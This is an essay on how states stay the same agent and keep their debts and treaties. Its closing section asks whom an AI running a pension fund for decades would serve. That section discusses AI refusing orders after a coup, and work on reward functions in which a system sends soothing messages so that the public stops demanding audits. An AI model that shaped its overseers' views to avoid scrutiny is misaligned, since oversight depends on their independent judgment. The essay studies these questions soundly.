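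An essay from St Edmund Hall MCR, the graduate common room of an Oxford college, distinguishes two meanings of "same" using Themistocles' threat to move Athens to Italy. Two copies of a book are the same in that they are exactly alike, but they are two books. An Athens rebuilt in Italy with all its old laws would have been just like the old city, but a creditor would want to know whether it was the old city. The author allows that there might be no true answer.

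### The same members, constitution or people

On the simplest account, a collective is just its members. The philosopher Derek Parfit held a version of this view about clubs and nations. Suppose a club stops meeting, and some years later several people start one with the same name and rules. Parfit thought that once we know who met, when, and under what rules, it is an empty question whether they revived the old club or started a copy. The members account appeals to people who have to repay a loan that others took out, because it ties a debt to the people who took it on.

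If a country were strictly identical to its set of members, every birth would create a new country. Jefferson's rule of 1789 was looser, since it let a nation's debts last until most of the adults who contracted them had died. Promises meant to last longer are difficult to account for under either view. In *Leviathan on a Leash*, Fleming mentions British bonds with no repayment date, issued between 1752 and 1927, which the government paid off in 2014. Few of the taxpayers who bore the cost had been alive when Britain issued the last of them.

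Fleming answers Parfit by comparing a reading group with an incorporated book club. If a reading group owes a bookshop money, each member owes a share, whereas the members of an incorporated club may owe nothing themselves. It then matters a great deal to the bookshop whether today's club is the one that ran up the bill. Fleming is right that the question has practical consequences. But Parfit could reply that the club's separate debt is just one of the rules its members follow, so the club is still only people and rules.

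Aristotle suggested that a city's identity lies chiefly in its constitution. One argument for this is that the same people can make up a state, an army and a congregation, so something besides the people must make the state what it is. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes used the old puzzle of the ship of Theseus to raise a serious difficulty for views that base identity on form. If shipwrights replace the ship's planks one by one, and someone reassembles the old planks in the same order, both ships have the form of the original. But they are two ships, so they can't both be the original.

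Fleming imagines a state whose subjects gradually move abroad and found a second state with an identical constitution. If having the same constitution were enough to make a state the same agent, both would be the original state, and a creditor could collect from either. A defender of this view could also require an unbroken constitutional history, but then a country could shed its debts by adopting a new constitution. Ecuador adopted one in 2008, and even President Correa did not argue that this cancelled its bonds.

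Grotius and Wolff held that a people remains the same under any constitution, and Jefferson relied on them in 1793. Nearly everyone who belongs to a people this year belonged to it last year, so it can outlast all the members it has at any one time. On this account, a revolution need not end a treaty, because the revolutionaries belong to the people in whose name the old government signed it.

The weakness of identifying a state with its people is that the two often don't match. Fleming points out that Jews have lived in the Levant since the fall of the ancient kingdoms of Israel, yet the present State of Israel dates from 1948. Nobody would hold it to the treaties of Judah. Germans also lived in two German states from 1949 to 1990.

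We also can't settle the matter by asking a people which state it has. The preamble to Hungary's 2011 constitution refers to a state that King Stephen built a thousand years ago. The St Edmund Hall essay argues that such beliefs help a community to last but can be plainly false, just as individuals can be wrong about who they are. In Yugoslavia the number of peoples was in dispute, so an appeal to "the people" could not decide which state continued.

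### Fleming's chain of representatives

Fleming develops his account from Hobbes, who wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that a multitude becomes one person when one man or one assembly represents it. A "person" in this sense need not be able to think or act. *Introduction to Leviathan on a Leash* compares the state to a character in a play and the sovereign to the actor who plays it. Hobbes's examples include a hospital and a bridge, which can have rights if an overseer acts for them. In an interview with E-International Relations, Fleming adds the Roman gods, who bought and sold property through their legal representatives. A state can likewise borrow money through its representatives without having a mind.

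Subjects authorise representatives, who act in the state's name, and the state distributes the benefits and burdens among its subjects. Fleming counts a government as authorised if it does not systematically coerce or indoctrinate its subjects and a substantial number of them accept it as legitimate.

The representatives must also act for the group as a whole. An accountant with fifty clients does not make them one person, because she acts for each of them separately. Hobbes thought a state needed a single sovereign, but Fleming requires only a system of representatives who recognise one another as acting for the same state, as the US president and Congress do even when they fight over a veto. If that recognition breaks down in a civil war, each faction's acts belong to the faction alone.

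A state continues for as long as the chain of governments representing it is unbroken. For a new government to be the next link, two things must be true:

1. It recognises the old government as its predecessor.
2. Either the old government recognises it as the successor, or the state's subjects accept it as legitimate.

In 2016 President Yahya Jammeh of The Gambia lost an election to Adama Barrow and refused to give way. Barrow could still be his successor, because the voters had chosen him. If succession required the outgoing ruler's agreement, a defeated ruler could end the state by withholding it.

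Fleming judges recognition more by what governments do than by what they say. Whatever Russia's leaders had said about the end of the Soviet Union, they treated the Soviet government as their predecessor by claiming its UN seat and keeping its ambassador there.

Only some of a new state's claims are evidence that it claims to be the same state as the old one. If a contract allows "Jane Smith" to use a path, her heir gets no right to use it, but if it allows "the owner of Lot B", whoever inherits the lot may use the path. Similarly, a new state can take over an old one's land, buildings and weapons without claiming to be that state, but it cannot take over the old state's UN membership, or demand repayment of money the old state lent, unless it makes that claim.

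Fleming applies the same test to Turkey, which told an arbitrator in the 1920s that it was not the Ottoman Empire and should not bear the empire's debts alone. But 85 per cent of the empire's civil servants and 93 per cent of its staff officers had kept their posts under the republic, so Fleming thinks the chain of continuity was intact.

A state's chain of representatives can also survive the loss of all its territory. While the Soviet Union held the Baltic states, their diplomats abroad kept working, using gold deposited in Western banks, and Estonia's consulate in New York continued to issue passports. Ethiopia under Italian occupation had little left besides its exiled emperor, Haile Selassie, but Fleming considers him just enough for the state to have continued. If a state loses all its representatives, even for a day, it ends, and anyone who later tries to revive it founds a new state.

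Under Fleming's rule, the continuity of the Baltic states depended on a few diplomats. If the last of them had died in the 1970s and nobody had replaced them, the Baltic states of 1991 would have been new states, even though the occupation would have been just as unlawful and the population the same. Fleming also grants that the diplomats probably could not have carried on without recognition from other countries, above all the United States.

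China is an even harder case for Fleming. The Republic's government moved to Taiwan in 1949 with many of its officials, so he concludes that Taiwan continues pre-war China and that the People's Republic seceded from it. On that view, Taiwan is the main debtor on the Hukuang bonds, although the railway they were issued to fund is on the mainland.

Fleming's conclusion about China is hard to reconcile with his treatment of Russia. Like Russia, the People's Republic claimed the old state's UN seat, and if its subjects accept it as legitimate, it meets both of his conditions. The government in Taipei has at least as good a claim, since it was the pre-war government. Two states would then both be the old one, which is the absurdity Hobbes found in the two ships. Fleming could answer that Beijing's one-party government lacks proper authorisation. But he treats North Korea's identity as fraudulent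 for that reason and holds that such a state can't have responsibilities at all, which would mean that China couldn't be responsible for repaying its loans.

### Fleming and his critics

Three other scholars discussed the theory in an online colloquium on the book. Lechner, in *Lechner on Leviathan on a Leash*, objects that Fleming makes representation central and treats authorisation as secondary. As she reads Hobbes, a covenant creates the state. People transfer rights to it, and its laws make them citizens, with rights they did not have before. If so, a theory concerned mainly with who represents whom neglects the act that first binds people.

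In *Reply to Critics*, Fleming answers that his account of identity already depends on authorisation, because only an authorised representative can unite a multitude, and anyone else is impersonating the state. This meets the objection about how the parts of his theory fit together. But he also says that the normative part owes as much to Rousseau and Bernard Williams as to Hobbes, so Hobbes's authority does little to support the conditions Fleming sets.

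Rilla argues in *Rilla on Leviathan on a Leash* that Hobbes's state is a fictional agent with a will of its own. A sovereign can play the state's part well or badly, which Rilla thinks would make no sense if the state's will were simply the sovereign's. Fleming replies that an actor can play Robin Hood badly even though Robin Hood has no will apart from the actor's.

Argentina is better evidence for Rilla's view. After the military dictatorship of 1976 to 1983, the elected government acknowledged the generals' crimes as "state terrorism", when it could have said that the generals had never acted for the country. The state also compensated the victims. Fleming replies that the crimes were Argentina's on his account too, since enough people had probably accepted the regime as legitimate. He adds that if only good governments could act for a state, authoritarian states would never be responsible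 for anything.

That is a good reason for a low threshold, but a threshold that makes Argentina responsible for the generals' murders will also make it liable for their loans. Such a threshold is also hard to reconcile with Fleming's requirement that an authorised government must not systematically coerce its subjects, since he calls the generals' government "repressive and murderous".

*Crignon on Leviathan on a Leash* argues that Fleming's theory needs two things outside the state: an international arena in which states recognise each other, and a law that binds them. Crignon thinks states cannot be persons to one another without both, and he says Hobbes accepted neither. He finds Fleming closer to the German philosopher Leibniz, who described states as persons under the law of nations.

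Fleming agrees that he needs binding international law, and says he has discarded Hobbes's absolute sovereignty to make room for it. But he denies that recognition by other states creates a state or keeps it going. Most countries stopped recognising Poland's government in exile in 1945, yet it survived in London until December 1990, when its last president handed the seals of office to Lech Wałęsa in Warsaw. Fleming concedes that his account may be too dismissive of outside recognition. The Yugoslav case suggests that it is, because the government in Belgrade claimed to continue the old federation but could not get the federation's seat.

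Crignon also holds that a state can be guilty, and cites President Jacques Chirac's 1995 speech on France's part in the wartime round-up of Jews in Paris. Fleming disagrees, arguing that a representative's acts can count as someone else's but her intentions cannot. If a man tells an estate agent to buy him a house and she chooses a red one, he has bought a red house without intending to buy a red one. On this view, France can owe compensation, but only individuals can be guilty. The disagreement hardly affects debts and treaties, since a state can be bound by either without being guilty of anything.

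Another article, *Leviathan Inc* (2021), argues that those who trace Hobbes's state to this kind of fictional representation have misread him. Fleming's test for continuity could still be a good one even if Hobbes never accepted it.

### List and Pettit on groups that form judgments

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit think organised groups can be agents in a fuller sense than Fleming allows. In *Group Agency* (2011), they argue that a group can hold judgments that are not simply those of its members. Suppose three ministers must decide whether to repay an inherited loan, and all agree that the state should pay if and only if the loan was valid and the state can afford it.

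| | Was the loan valid? | Can the state afford it? | Should the state pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Minister B | Yes | No | No |
| Minister C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each minister's views are consistent, but if the ministers decide all three questions by majority vote, they will find that the loan is valid and affordable and still refuse to repay it.

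List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting procedure can always give complete and consistent results if it accepts any consistent set of opinions, weighs all members equally and treats every question alike. A consistent group must therefore relax one of these demands. For example, the ministers could vote only on validity and affordability, and let those results decide whether to pay. They would then pay, although two of the three think they should not.

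The problem also arises over time. A cabinet may find a loan valid one year and affordable the next, and by the time payment is due it may have new members who disagree. They can follow the earlier findings or openly revise one of them. If they ignore the record whenever the majority shifts, nobody can sensibly make an agreement with the cabinet.

List and Pettit mainly explain what makes a group an agent, but their theory also suggests an account of continuity. On this account, a collective stays the same agent as long as it keeps forming judgments in the same organised way and treats its earlier judgments as its own until it revises them. The account is attractive because it makes keeping commitments part of being an agent rather than a separate duty.

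The account works best for parliaments, courts and companies. It is harder to apply to autocracies, where the state's judgments may be only the ruler's. Fleming asks whether Russia or Vladimir Putin intended to invade Crimea, and doubts that a theory suited to committees can be extended to whole states.

It is not obvious how far a reform can go before it creates a new agent. A parliament that changes its voting rules is presumably still the same agent, while a junta that closes the parliament is presumably a different one. If closing the parliament did create a new agent, and a new agent owed nothing, generals could escape a democracy's debts by overthrowing it.

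### The accounts compared

In the table, "yes" means that an account treats the later body as the same agent that made the commitment. The members column uses Jefferson's majority of surviving adults.

| Change | Members | Constitution | People | Chain of representatives | Way of judging | Obligation treated as binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary election | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
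| Athens, 403 BC: oligarchy to democracy | Yes | No | Yes | Doubtful | No | Yes, the city repaid the loan |
| France, 1793: monarchy to republic | Yes | No | Yes | Probably | No | Yes, the US treaties stood until 1798 |
| Russia, 1918: empire to Soviet state | Yes, for recent loans | No | Yes | Doubtful | No | No, though Moscow later paid a little |
| Yugoslavia, 1992: old federation to Serbia and Montenegro | No | No | No | Arguably | No | Yes, for a share of the debts |
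| Baltic states, 1940 to 1991 | No | Latvia only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, for pre-war treaties |

For an ordinary election, every account clearly gives the answer "yes". The accounts give different answers in the other cases, and none matches the last column in every case. The people account matches it in four of the six cases. The chain account matches it in three, and its answers for the other three are uncertain.

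Under the constitution and judgment accounts, the Athenian democracy was a new agent, yet it repaid the loan. Two factions had each claimed to act for the city during the civil war, so on Fleming's account the loan probably belonged to one of them. The peace terms also made each side responsible for its own debts. The city paid for the sake of reconciliation, so the payment is poor evidence that the city had been the borrower.

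The French case is better evidence, because even Hamilton accepted that the treaties bound the nation and not just the king. On Fleming's account, France probably remained the same agent under the Republic, since the Republic's minister claimed rights under the king's treaties, though it was uncertain in 1793 how far the French accepted the Republic.

Soviet Russia had much the same people as the empire but refused to pay the empire's debts. That does not count against the people account, because a debtor can refuse to pay what it owes. The case is less clear on the chain account, because the Bolsheviks disowned the tsar's government but kept his share in running a Manchurian railway. By Fleming's distinction, the railway was property that a new state could inherit.

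Yugoslavia is the opposite case. Serbia and Montenegro, which most accounts treat as a new agent, took on a share of Yugoslavia's debts in return for IMF membership and a share of the assets. Fleming's conditions arguably favour Belgrade's old claim to be the same state as the federation, since its government treated the federal government as its predecessor and gave up the claim only in 2000. But the federation may already have lost its unity when four republics stopped recognising its institutions.

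The Baltic states are the strongest case for the chain account, which explains why they kept their pre-war treaties and refused Soviet debts after half a century without governments at home. Lawyers reach the same result by making an exception for unlawful annexation. Fleming objects that they then need another exception for annexations that have lasted too long to undo, as in Hawaii.

### Obligations that pass without identity or fail despite it

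Fleming presumes that a new state has no debts, but he lists ways to overturn that presumption. A state may agree to take on its predecessor's obligations, as the Czechs and Slovaks did. It may continue the earlier state's wrongdoing and so become responsible for all of it. Or it may inherit property, in which case it should also take on a proportionate share of the debts. He thinks Ukraine, which received about 18 per cent of the Soviet Black Sea Fleet, should have taken on Soviet debt in proportion to all the Soviet assets it acquired.

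He limits an heir's debts to the value of what it inherits, as most modern legal systems do for people. Suppose a state with $30 billion of debt dissolves, and one of the new states gets a tenth of its public property, worth $2 billion. A tenth of the debt is $3 billion, but the new state would owe only $2 billion. A continuing state has no such limit. In cases like this, whether a country is the same state or an heir affects how much it owes more than whether it owes anything.

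Fleming thinks treaties are different, because many of them are personal to the states that signed them. An independent Quebec would not automatically become a party to the North American Free Trade Agreement, even if it took a share of Canada's public buildings and debts.

In *Anatomy of the State*, published by the Mises Institute, the American libertarian Murray Rothbard rejects the comparison with inheritance. He argues that revolutionaries who overthrow a king can hardly be held responsible for his debts, because a government is not a true heir to its predecessor's property in the way a child is. But revolutionaries also take over the old government's assets, such as its treasury and railways, which makes his argument less persuasive.

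A state can also remain the same state after a change of regime without owing a debt claimed from the earlier one. In the Tinoco case, the state's identity determined which state the bank's claim was against, but the bank still had to show that it had lent to that state and not to the man who ran it.

Some people would go further with treaties and excuse even a state that plainly signed. Fleming's article *A Political Theory of Treaty Repudiation* compares two recent breaches. Russia violated a treaty on intermediate-range missiles for military advantage, while Canada violated a drugs convention when it legalised cannabis in 2018. Fleming sees a moral difference, because Canada was carrying out a law that most of its citizens supported. But popular support alone can't be enough, since most citizens might vote to stop paying foreign bondholders. It is a better excuse when the breach mainly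 affects life at home and does little harm to the other parties.

Fleming also told E-International Relations that time limits on treaties deserve reconsideration, partly because many perpetual treaties are connected to empire. His example is the treaties that legitimise the American presence in Cuba. Such a time limit would end an obligation even though both states still existed.

### Thompson's argument from our own promises

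If identity does not settle what a state owes, its citizens need some other reason to keep promises made before they were born. Janna Thompson, an Australian philosopher, offered one in *Taking Responsibility for the Past* (2002), a book largely about broken treaties with indigenous peoples. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A society that signs a lasting treaty means to bind its successors, and believes that they ought to keep it.
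2. It can be entitled to expect this only if later generations generally ought to keep the commitments of earlier ones.
3. It therefore has to accept the same duty towards the commitments of its own predecessors.

The argument does not require anyone now living to have approved the old treaty or gained from it. Thompson counts it as an advantage that the argument does not depend on gain, because an injustice may leave no benefits for anyone alive today. The argument applies with some force to China, which refuses to repay the empire's bonds while selling bonds that later governments will have to repay.

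A society could also be consistent by making no long-term promises, which is almost what Jefferson wanted for public debt. So Thompson's argument shows that a country may not bind its successors while ignoring its predecessors' promises, but it does not by itself show that the old creditor has a right to the money. In practice, few governments could do without long-term loans and permanent borders.

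Individual citizens can also object that they never asked to be members. A government that sells thirty-year bonds has made a promise, but a citizen who voted against it, or was ten years old at the time, has not. Thompson treats the duty as one that citizens have as members of a lasting political society, rather like the duty to obey laws passed before they were born. This is plausible where the society protects its members and lets them change its course, but much less plausible for people whom the state shelled or kept from voting.

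Fleming tries to answer the objection by comparing the state to guardianship. A guardian can hire a lawyer for a child, and the lawyer's acts count as the child's, provided that somebody can object if the lawyer neglects the child's interests. He argues that today's adults can likewise authorise a government on behalf of children and people not yet born. If it harms them, voters can remove it, campaigners can protest for them, and they can condemn it themselves when they grow up. Fleming thinks the justification is weaker for these people than for adults who authorised the government themselves, especially when the burden is heavy. He does not extend the justification to competent adults who reject the state, and if they have to pay, he regards it as a kind of collateral damage.

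The comparison with guardians is helpful, but public borrowing often lacks the independent oversight that makes guardianship acceptable. A judge could remove a guardian who mortgaged a child's house to pay for his own holidays. Voters who borrow for their own benefit judge their own conduct, and the people who will repay the loan can condemn them only after the money has been spent.

Neither argument gives a new government a general right to disown inherited obligations. Syria's finance minister has refused to pay Iran while arranging to repay most of another inherited debt over fifteen years, a schedule that may well outlast his government. By Thompson's reasoning, he cannot claim that a change of regime cancels debts and still expect the next regime to honour that arrangement. He can refuse on the ground that Iran's loans paid for a war on Syrians, as long as he would let his own successors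 refuse to repay a loan for the same reason.

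## Whom an AI serving the public over decades would serve

States have so far acted through people, who eventually leave office. An AI system could act for a state across many changes of government, and its designers would have to decide whose wishes it should follow.

Suppose a government puts an AI system in charge of the state pension fund and instructs it to manage the money "for the public". For forty years the system invests the reserves, pays pensions and answers questions about them. At the start, parliament promises workers a pension worth half their final salary. In year 12 army officers seize power and order the system to lend them the reserves, then lose power two years later. The country adopts a new constitution in year 20. In year 28 a new majority votes to cut pensions to a third of final salary, even for people who have paid in since the beginning. By then, at current American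 death rates, nearly half of the people who were adults at the start have died.

In law, an agent's principal is the person or body it acts for. "The public" could mean at least four different principals, and they would want different things from the fund.

| Principal | After an election | After the coup | When a new majority rejects the old promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government of the day | Follow the new ministers | Lend the officers the reserves | Pay the lower pension when ministers order it |
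| The citizens now living | Follow the new ministers, as far as they do what citizens want | Refuse, unless most citizens support the officers | Pay the lower pension |
| The constitutional order | Follow the new ministers within their legal powers | Refuse | Pay the lower pension if the cut is lawful |
| A people that includes past and future members | Follow the new ministers, unless they spend what later members will need | Refuse if the loan would endanger later pensions | Weigh the older workers' claim against the cost to younger ones |

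The choice matters mainly when someone orders a large or irreversible change. On an ordinary day, all four would have the system pay pensions on time and invest sensibly.

### Obeying ministers or obeying the law

If the system serves the government of the day, voters can change its instructions by changing the government. Civil servants are also meant to follow the elected government, but in practice they limit what ministers can do. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, draws on his time as a lawyer in the US Justice Department to argue that nobody can really govern millions of employees who hold their own information and use their own judgment. AI could remove this limit by applying a president's preferences directly to decisions across the executive branch. He thinks this fits current American constitutional doctrine and needs no great advance in technology.

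Human staff would give the pension fund some protection in year 12. An order to empty it would pass through accountants and lawyers, and some of them might delay, leak or refuse it. If the system obeys every order from the ministry, the officers need to capture only the ministry. But staff who can obstruct a junta can also obstruct an elected government that has just won a mandate for change.

The obvious alternative is to bind the system to the law. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose designing AI agents to obey human laws, which would then refuse illegal orders from the people they work for. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) want governments to verify that such agents follow the law before giving them any public power. If a statute forbids lending the reserves without a vote of parliament, a law-following system would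 refuse the officers.

*Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) describes a legal difficulty. The law imposes duties on persons, and an AI system is not a person, so a system told to follow the law currently has no legal duties to follow. One solution is to give AI agents legal duties without the full rights of legal persons. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) calls this the proposal's central innovation and compares it with a category in Spanish law, entities without legal personality. The difficulty is smaller for a pension fund because its human trustees already have legal duties, so the designers could forbid the system to do anything that would put the trustees in breach.

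It is harder to say which law the system should follow after a coup, because the officers will issue decrees and call them law. If the system rejects every decree that breaks the old constitution, it will also reject a popular revolution, which was Taft's objection to that standard in the Tinoco award. But if the system accepts whichever law officials are enforcing, it will again be serving the government of the day.

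Obeying the law does not guarantee a decent result either. An AI system bound by South African law could have accepted the lawful change of constitution in 1993 without difficulty, but it would also have administered apartheid in the decades before.

O'Keefe and colleagues call their account a first step that leaves many important questions unanswered. LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises a discussion among more than forty scholars without trying to establish a consensus.

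A government can also replace a system whose limits it dislikes. In late February 2026 President Trump ordered US agencies to stop using products from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. A day later Sam Altman, the head of its rival OpenAI, announced that the Pentagon would have full access to OpenAI's systems for "any lawful purpose", according to QOSHE's *What the Anthropic blow-up says about constitutional rights* (2026). A developer's safeguards in the pension system will therefore last only as long as the government uses that developer's product. A contract for "any lawful purpose" also doesn't specify who decides what is lawful after the officers have dismissed the judges.

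### A promise that a later majority rejects

Treating the citizens now living as the principal does not settle how the system should handle the pension cut of year 28. A majority voted for the cut, but the workers who have paid in for 28 years are also citizens now living, and many planned their lives around the promise. Serving citizens therefore requires a rule for combining their wishes. If that rule is majority voting, the system will in practice follow parliament.

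Counting past and future members as part of the people brings in interests that a vote leaves out, such as those of children who will pay for today's pensions. But the dead and the unborn cannot give instructions, so the system or its designers would have to estimate what they would want. A people that spans generations therefore works better as a limit on another principal's orders than as a source of orders. For example, the designers could forbid any government to spend reserves that the fund will need in thirty years.

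Under the test in Fleming's *Leviathan on a Leash* (2020), later citizens may refuse an obligation that really is their state's if it burdens them heavily and they lacked a "genuine presence" in the decision that created it. A 25-year-old in year 28 might meet both conditions, but a 60-year-old who voted for the promise would not.

Fleming had debts, treaties and reparations in mind, so applying his test to a state's promises to its own workers goes beyond what he claims. He also leaves the judgment to current citizens, who decide whether earlier governments took enough account of their interests. If the system applied the test itself and blocked the cut, it would take that decision away from them.

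### Who answers for what the system does

Fleming also discusses machines that act for states. The law has usually treated a machine as a tool, so the person who uses it is responsible for what it does. This works badly for a system that learns and makes decisions, because such a system may do harm that neither its maker nor its user could have foreseen. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested making such robots "electronic persons", with an insurance fund to pay for the damage they cause.

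Fleming prefers to treat robots as representatives. A robot can act for somebody else but cannot represent itself or take responsibility for what it does. If a state has authorised a robot to act in its name, the robot's acts are the state's, and nobody has to trace them to a particular official.

On this view, the ordinary continuity rule covers the pension system's contracts. If the system signs a thirty-year lease in year 5, the state still owes the rent in year 34, whoever governs. But Fleming does not discuss what happens to a robot's authority when the government that authorised it falls, and his rule for attributing the robot's acts does not settle whom it should obey. In year 12 the system must decide whether to make the loan before any court can rule on whether the loan was an act of the state.

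List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, goes further than Fleming and treats advanced AI systems, like organised groups, as agents that act on something like beliefs and goals. He suggests that a group agent is a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics. In his view, humans are responsible for an AI system's acts only if they operated, authorised or designed it, and their combined responsibility may fall short of the harm it does.

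That shortfall is likely to grow over forty years. By year 35, the designers may be dead and the minister who approved the system retired, and the operators will have inherited software they didn't choose. List would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes work only if their makers have built them to act as moral agents or somebody else has agreed to take on the liability. The state is a natural candidate to take it on because it outlasts everyone involved.

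*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that the demand for moral AI is too onerous, given the technical challenges and the other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that transferring liability to a group fills the gap only if there is an independent reason to hold the group responsible. Fleming's theory is an attempt to supply such a reason for states. Even if it succeeds, it settles whom pensioners should sue after the reserves have gone, but not whether the system should hand the reserves over.

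### A public whose views the system helps to form

Loans and treaties can change a country, but the text of a treaty doesn't change in response to voters, while the pension system can adjust its messages to their reactions. It sends them statements, forecasts their pensions and answers their questions, so by year 40 most voters may have learned nearly everything they know about the fund from the system that runs it. If the system is meant to follow the public's wishes, it will have helped to form them.

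Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse this problem for a single person. Most methods for making AI act on human preferences assume that those preferences stay fixed. Their model instead gives the person a changeable state of mind, θ, and a reward function, R_θ, which scores each of the system's actions as the person would in that state. The system's actions can change θ. The designer must then choose which state of mind should do the scoring:

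- **Real-time reward** adds up R_θt, so the person scores each action in the state of mind they have at the time.
- **Initial reward** adds up R_θ0, so the person's original state of mind scores everything.
- **Final reward** adds up R_θH, so the state of mind they end up with scores everything.

One of their examples is a man called Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want more of them if the system turned him into a believer. The same structure fits the pension fund. Suppose the system can send soothing messages that make people stop asking for independent audits. A wary public scores a year of these messages at −100, and a public that they have already soothed scores it at +100. A year without messages scores 0 and leaves the public wary. Over forty years the totals are:

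| Scoring rule | Messages every year | No messages | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | −100 + (39 × 100) = 3,800 | 0 | Messages |
| Initial | 40 × −100 = −4,000 | 0 | No messages |
| Final | 40 × 100 = 4,000 | 0 | Messages |

With real-time scoring, the messages break even after two years and produce a net gain from the third. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a simplified model in which a person can move once, and irreversibly, from one state of mind to another. If the move raises the long-run average score by enough, real-time scoring favours causing it whenever the system plans far enough ahead. A system built to serve for decades could therefore be especially prone to causing such changes. Planning over a shorter period doesn't fully solve the problem, because the system may then favour tricks such as clickbait, whose harms appear later.

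Initial scoring seems safer, but only because the public in the example starts out wary. If the public started out soothed, the system would score best by keeping people soothed, even after some had begun to have doubts. Under initial scoring, the adults of year 1 would also judge what the system does in year 40, when most of them would be dead. Jefferson objected to laws that never expire for much the same reason.

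Carroll and colleagues compare eight scoring rules and find that each either permits influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be very useful. The most cautious rule allows an action only if the person would consider it at least as good as having no AI system, in every state of mind they could reach. Paying pensions on time would probably pass this test, but almost any change to who pays and who receives would fail, because some possible public would object.

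Other rules rely on what the person would have thought if the system had done nothing. After thirty years, nobody could work out what voters would have thought about pensions without the system.

These results concern one person. Carroll and colleagues think their model could extend to the changing preferences of a whole society, but leave that to later work. A society is more complicated because its views also change as people are born and die. A new voter has no earlier opinion of the fund to compare with the one the system has encouraged.

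The designers could avoid part of the problem by giving the system a target that does not depend on approval, such as keeping enough money to pay every pension the fund owes. The system would then have no direct incentive to reassure anyone. But parliament decides what pensions the fund owes, partly based on the system's forecasts, so a cautious forecast in year 27 could help cause the cut in year 28.

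A government might also order the influence. Rozenshtein expects AI to let presidents flood public debate with messages written for each citizen, and argues that American free-speech law does not limit how much the government may say. If ministers controlled the pension system, they could have it tell every worker that the opposition would ruin the fund.

### Review dates, renewed mandates and fixed procedures

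Parliament could require outside experts to examine the system every ten years and recommend changes. This would catch errors that nobody foresaw at the start, but the experts would need records that the system did not produce and people who still know how to run a pension fund. Both cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong. Regular reviews also make the promised pensions less secure, since workers would be saving for forty years under rules that might change four times. Madison had a similar worry about property under laws that expire.

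A renewed mandate is stricter, because the system would lose its authority unless parliament voted to continue it. This fits Fleming's view, which he put to Wessels, that later citizens may reject what an earlier generation authorised on their behalf. Fleming also cites John Stuart Mill, who thought nations should not bind themselves for longer than people can foresee. Forty years is well beyond what anyone can foresee about an AI system.

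If parliament deadlocks and the system's mandate lapses, pensioners could go unpaid. To prevent this, the system could keep paying pensions under the last valid rules but make no new investments. Returns would be lower, and a minority that likes the existing rules would have a reason to block the vote.

The vote may also be poor evidence of what people want. Carroll and colleagues point out that retraining a system on fresh preferences may not free a person whose preferences it has locked in, because that person may ask for more of the same. Likewise, voters in year 30 might renew the mandate because they have heard thirty years of reassuring statements. A partial remedy would be to have human administrators run the fund in one region throughout. Voters could then compare results and hear from people who do not depend on the system, and the country would keep some staff who could take over.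 The region might earn less on its savings, and its residents would reasonably ask why the loss should fall on them.

Parliament could also tie the system to procedures instead of persons. The system would accept an order only if parliament had passed it, the official gazette had published it and no court had suspended it. Changes of minister would cause no trouble, nor would the new constitution of year 20 if the country adopted it under the old one's amendment rules. But people can corrupt a procedure while keeping its form. In 404 BC the Athenian Assembly, under intimidation, voted to hand power to the Thirty, and a system that checked only for a valid vote would have obeyed them.

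After an irregular change of power, the safest rule for an AI may be to continue routine work and refuse anything large or irreversible until a free election or an independent court has confirmed who governs. An AI running a water system would keep supplying water under the junta, since people need it whoever governs, but would refuse to cut off a rebellious town. One running a pension system would keep paying pensions but would not release the reserves. Neither would have to choose a principal in the middle of a coup, because all four possible principals would probably accept the routine payments, and the reserves would still be there for whoever turns out to have the right to spend them.

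The rule has drawbacks too. It would delay a revolutionary government with wide support and urgent needs, perhaps for years if the country could not safely hold an election. Refusing to act can also do irreversible harm, for example if the fund holds bonds that are quickly losing value. Somebody would have to decide beforehand which elections count as free and which courts as independent. The officers could also switch the system off and hire accountants, so its refusal would protect the reserves only if replacing it took longer than the two years they stayed in power.
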